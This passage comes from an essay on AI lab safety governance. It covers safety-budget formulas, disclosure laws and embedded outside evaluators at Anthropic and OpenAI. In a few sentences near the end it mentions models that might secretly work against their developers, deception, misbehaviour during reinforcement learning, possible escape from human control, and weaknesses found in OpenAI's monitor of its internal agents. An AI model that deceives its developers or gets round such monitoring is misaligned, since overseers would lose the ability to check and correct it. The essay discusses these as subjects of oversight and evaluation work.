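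A budget set as a share of revenue grows fastest, then falls by $255 million in a single quarter. The cut comes at a bad time, because managers who have just missed their sales target are likely to be in a hurry to release something. The lab could instead use the average revenue of the past four quarters, much as Alaska's formula used five years of income. With Anthropic's actual figures for the year to September 2026, 5% of the average comes to $441 million. If revenue fell 30% in the next quarter, the budget would still rise to $565 million, because that quarter would replace an even weaker one from 2025. But the budget would be smaller at the height of the boom.

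A slower rise in the safety budget may be a good thing. A team whose budget grows twelvefold in a year will struggle to hire enough good people and could waste much of the money, as oil governments often did. If the lab let the team keep unspent money, the team wouldn't have to rush to spend it.

The share of computing follows the amount of work better than the other two, because a lab that trains more or larger models uses more computing power. It also holds steady in the slump as long as the lab has to keep paying for its chips. But it doesn't pay salaries, and a team can't use computing power without people to run the tests.

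### How managers could get round each rule

Managers can get around a rule that sets aside a fixed sum without any trickery. They can pay the sum on time every quarter while growth makes it too small to matter. Liberia's debt limit, though a cap rather than a required payment, was also so loose that the government kept within it without trying.

The obvious way for a lab to get around a rule that reserves a share of revenue for safety is to relabel existing spending. Suppose a lab has 500 engineers who stop its chatbot from making mistakes, and each costs $200,000 a quarter. The lab would employ them anyway, because customers want a reliable chatbot. If it moves them to the safety budget, it meets $100 million of its quarterly obligation without running one extra test for dangerous abilities. Chad did much the same when it declared security a priority area. Even an honest lab would find it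 hard to separate safety spending from commercial spending, because protection against hackers both pleases customers and keeps dangerous models from being stolen.

A lab could also change what counts as revenue. When a cloud company sells a lab's model and keeps a share of the price, the lab might count the full price or only its own share. Switching to the smaller figure would cut the safety budget without changing the percentage set aside, just as Ecuador's new calculation lowered its reported debt.

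If a rule reserves a share of computing for safety, managers can meet it with lower-quality computing. They might give the safety team older chips, hours in the middle of the night, or time that a product team can interrupt. They could also count part of an ordinary training run as safety work because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. If the lab calculates the share over a whole year, it can give the team too little computing before a launch and make up the hours afterwards, when it is too late for tests to affect the launch.

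Defining the budget by who controls it would prevent some of this. Money or computing time would count only if the head of the safety team could decide how to use it and refuse to give it back. The 500 reliability engineers would count only if that person could reassign them to testing, which the product managers probably wouldn't accept. The head of safety would still need protection from dismissal, because otherwise the chief executive could replace them with someone more obliging.

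None of these budgets would pay for a pause, which costs far more than the tests that lead to it. A lab would need a reserve for that, the closest equivalent to a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay roughly $17.5 billion a quarter in the year after September 2026. Less than a fifth of what it raised in its public share sale would have covered one quarter's payments. The reserve would probably last longer than three months, because customers would keep paying for older models.

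The company already has more cash than that, so the reserve would add protection only if managers couldn't spend it on more chips. The Alaskan record suggests giving someone else a veto, for example by requiring the company to get the consent of Anthropic's trust before spending the money on anything except a pause. That would work only as long as the founders and employees couldn't overrule the trust on this.

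## Rules that force disclosure

Trustees, regulators and staff can defend a safety budget or a right to delay a release only if they find out in time that managers want to cut or remove it. Disclosure rules are meant to ensure that they do. Oil and mining companies have faced such rules for more than twenty years, and the results give some idea of what similar rules can do for AI.

### Matching payments with receipts

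The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which British prime minister Tony Blair announced in 2002, is a voluntary standard for countries with oil, gas or mines. More than fifty countries have joined. Companies publish what they paid the government in taxes, royalties and fees, and the government publishes what it received. In the standard procedure, an independent administrator, often an accounting firm, compares the two sets of figures. If an oil company reports paying $100 million in royalties and the treasury recorded only $92 million, someone has to explain the $8 million difference.

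This comparison can detect money that disappears on its way to the treasury, but not money that an official steals after it arrives. It also can't detect that a minister sold a drilling licence too cheaply, because the company's figures and the government's would still match. The initiative has gradually asked for more disclosure, including contracts signed since 2021 and the names of the people who ultimately own the companies.

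In each country, a committee of officials, company representatives and campaigners oversees the reports. Every few years the initiative's international board checks whether the country is following the standard, and it can suspend a country that isn't. The board cannot fine anyone, and a government that dislikes its verdict can leave. Azerbaijan left in March 2017, days after the board suspended it over its treatment of campaign groups. The United States stopped taking part as a reporting country later that year.

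The initiative has been much better at getting figures published than at reducing corruption. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) reviewed earlier evaluations in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* They concluded that the initiative had spread the idea of transparency and set a working standard, but that its effect on development was much harder to see. Sovacool and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, followed the first 16 countries to meet the standard. On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better after joining than before, and no better than other countries.

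*Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) was more positive. It found that corruption tended to grow over time in mineral-rich countries and that membership in the initiative gave some protection against this. Countries choose whether to join, which weakens all these comparisons. A government that already wants to reduce corruption may be more likely to sign up, and one that wants aid may sign up and change nothing.

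Mozambique met the standard in 2012. Over the next two years, state-owned companies secretly borrowed more than $1 billion with government guarantees. These loans were among the hidden debts that later led the IMF to suspend its support. The initiative's reports covered payments from gas companies to the treasury, not these loans, so they could balance while the country took on debts it couldn't afford.

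### Telling the leaders or telling everyone

Mozambique was also the site of the best experiment on who should receive the information. Armand, Coutts, Vicente and Vilela (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, worked in 206 communities in Cabo Delgado, the northern province near the large gas fields. They divided the communities at random into four groups of roughly equal size:

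- One group received no information from the researchers.
- In another, only the local leader learned about the gas and the money it might bring.
- In another, the leader and the residents both learned about it.
- In the last, residents also met in small groups to discuss how to spend the money.

The researchers surveyed about 2,000 residents, used location data on violent incidents, and observed behaviour directly. For example, they gave leaders resources meant for the community and watched what the leaders did with them.

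Where only the leaders had the information, they captured more of the community's resources, and people competed harder for a share of the money. Where residents also had it and could discuss it, they organized more to make demands of those in power, and there was less violence. Telling only the leaders was therefore worse than telling nobody, at least on measures of elite capture.

Because the researchers chose the groups at random, the comparison avoids the problem with studies of the EITI. But it covers a few months in one very poor province, before any gas revenue had arrived, so it measures reactions to an expected windfall rather than a real one. The experiment also didn't prevent the armed insurgency that began in Cabo Delgado in October 2017 and went on to kill thousands of people.

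The experiment is a reason to be wary of reports that only a lab's executives or directors receive. Someone who learns early that a model is worth billions, or that a test has failed, can use the knowledge to act responsibly or to act before others can object. Unlike a village chief, a board has legal duties and lawyers to advise it on them, but it is still safer to tell several groups with different interests, such as staff, regulators and the public.

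### How companies fought the rule on oil payments

Companies can weaken the disclosure rules that cover them. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed oil, gas and mining companies publish their payments to governments, project by project.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress passed section 1504 |
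| 2012 | The SEC issued its first rule |
| 2013 | A federal court struck it down after the American Petroleum Institute and other business groups sued |
| 2016 | The SEC issued a second rule with fuller reasons |
| 2017 | Congress and President Trump cancelled it |
| 2020 | The SEC issued a third, weaker rule |
| 2024 | Most companies' first reports fell due |

The court found that the SEC had wrongly believed the law required it to publish each company's full report, and had not properly justified its refusal to exempt countries that ban such disclosures. It didn't object to disclosure itself. The SEC corrected both errors in 2016. Congress then cancelled the revised rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in both houses overturn a recent regulation and prevents the agency from issuing another in "substantially the same" form.

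Section 1504 remained law, so the SEC still had to write a rule, but it could not restore the old one. The 2020 rule lets a company combine several contracts into one "project" if they cover the same resource, extracted the same way in the same province or state. Suppose a company has three oil contracts in one province and pays $50 million, $50 million and $5 million. Under the older definition, residents near the third field could ask why it brought in so little. Under the new one, they may see only the $105 million total.

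Companies argued that publishing project figures would help competitors who didn't have to publish theirs. That was a reasonable worry in 2010, but the European Union and Canada soon adopted their own project-level rules, so by 2017 opponents of the American rule could no longer say that nobody had tried such a rule. Large companies such as Shell and BP have published project-level reports for years.

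The American companies delayed the first reports by about a decade and got an easier rule, without having to win the argument permanently. Frontier AI changes so fast that a lab could gain more from a two-year delay than an oil company gained from a ten-year one.

### Money for and against state AI laws

AI companies and their executives now spend heavily to influence regulation. Leading the Future, a political group founded in August 2025, reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group wants a single national policy instead of different state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate groups that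 support candidates friendly to the industry.

On the other side, Anthropic endorsed California's transparency law in 2025 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had already raised more than six times as much, although both sides had other donors and these figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

The windfall has made such spending easy to afford. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million in under three hours. A company that opposed a law could spend several times that amount and still lose far less than it would by delaying a model for a week. A windfall could therefore weaken outside checks before internal ones, although Anthropic's donation shows that the same money can also support outside checks.

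### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws that make large AI developers publish their safety rules. The laws overlap, but Illinois adds a requirement that the other two lack.

| Law | What a large developer must disclose | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Its safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days | No required auditor; the state attorney general can sue |
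| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new state office receives the filings; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

California's law applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but the public doesn't see these summaries. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger.

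SB 53 requires a lab to follow the safety framework it publishes but sets no minimum standard of safety. A lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it violates the framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since firm promises now carry much more legal risk than vague ones. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced most of its duty to pause. It didn't give the law as a reason, but the law is a possible cause, along with money and competition.

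New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

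Fines of this size matter less as a company's revenue grows, for the same reason that a fixed safety budget does. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 95 minutes in the third quarter of 2025, and about every eight minutes a year later. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation, but how much that hurts the company depends on whether customers care about the breach.

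Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. An auditor could check whether a lab ran the tests described in its framework. But if the framework mostly requires explanations, as Anthropic's now does, a company could pass by providing them. A yearly audit may also come long after a model has gone on sale.

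A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check $17.0 billion in revenue against bank records and contracts, but no equivalent records exist for checking a claim that the risk is low.

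### What investors are entitled to know

Some of the most useful disclosures about Anthropic came from securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety. The company's prospectus disclosed the size of its computing commitments, the founders' majority of the general vote and the arrangement for overruling its trust. Independent accountants audited the annual accounts, and SEC staff reviewed the filing. Investors can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A $1 million fine is trivial by comparison, because damages could depend on how much investors lost.

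But a company only has to disclose what matters to investors. Anthropic must report how many people it employs, but it doesn't have to report how many of them test models for dangerous abilities. A cut in testing time might never appear in its accounts unless it led to a disaster or a lawsuit. OpenAI, which is still private, doesn't have to publish a prospectus or quarterly results.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

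Labs have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, where they can see unpublished information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

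The team's first large report shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

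Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a serious reason, because publishing a lab's best methods might make the race faster. METR could state its conclusions, disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing in general terms, but readers still can't check the main estimate.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in a different Anthropic report "justified on balance". The two reports covered different subjects, so the contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

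Anthropic also cancelled part of METR's work, a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That figure would have best shown whether the boom was crowding out safety work. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety, but it could end the check without anyone else's consent.

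The arrangement has still produced information that the public wouldn't otherwise have. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

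The difference matters because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review was a modest success for disclosure because it was likely to change the public report, but it didn't need to stop anything.

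### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI. The programme that followed two months later looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.
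- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says the access is not "employee-level", but it will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

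The restriction on internal models keeps some of the most important evidence from the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found such a problem in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

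However, the complete report will also go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This makes the pilot stronger in one respect than METR's work at Anthropic, as long as the committee uses its power. If the committee did nothing, the public might never learn what it had read. In the Mozambican experiment, too, the leaders who misused their knowledge were the ones who knew more than everyone else.

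Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six staff inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that managers had cut a test from ten days to three, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as dated test records, before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions.

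OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. This is reasonable when the company needs time to fix a security flaw, because publishing too soon could help attackers. But if the delay lasts until after a launch, the report comes too late to help decide whether to launch.

Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that embedded evaluators can lead to practical changes. Bot Mutiny summarizes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this.

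### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR states on its website that it also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot except to cover computing and equipment.

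Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This shows the financing effect, since few companies could have afforded such a sum before the boom. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

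An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still have other ties to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some lab employees and has acknowledged strong social ties between its staff and lab staff, which Gyges thinks would disqualify an ordinary auditor. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had also discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

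METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. OpenAI's pilots end on their own, so it doesn't need to cancel them. Transluce hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

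### A checklist for useful disclosure

These questions help to tell disclosure that can change a decision from disclosure that only describes one:

1. Does the information arrive while managers can still change their minds?
2. Is it specific enough that someone could prove it wrong?
3. Can an outsider check it against the original records?
4. Does it reach someone who wants to act on it and has the power to do so?
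5. Would ignoring it cost more than complying?
6. Can the company narrow or end the disclosure by itself?

The table applies four of these questions to the current arrangements.

| Disclosure | In time for a release? | Outside check? | Who could act on it? | Can the company end it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's model reports | Only just, since they can come out on release day | Not required | The attorney general, if the lab broke the law | No |
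| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Often not | Yes | Illinois regulators, for breaches of the law | No |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Not designed for this | Yes, for the accounts | Investors and the SEC | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly | Yes, but the public sees only part of the evidence | Mainly Anthropic's managers and directors | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Possibly | Yes, within limits OpenAI sets | The foundation's safety committee | Yes, by refusing access or not renewing |

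The legal requirements are hard to escape, but they mostly come late or go unchecked. Evaluators can examine a model early enough only if the company permits it. A law could remove that dependence by giving them a right of access that a lab can't withdraw. It could also require labs to submit a short notice two weeks before each major release, listing how many days of testing the safety team requested, how many it received and what share of computing power it controlled. An embedded evaluator could check these figures against internal records without revealing how the model works, and a regulator would still have time before the release to ask about any shortfall in testing.
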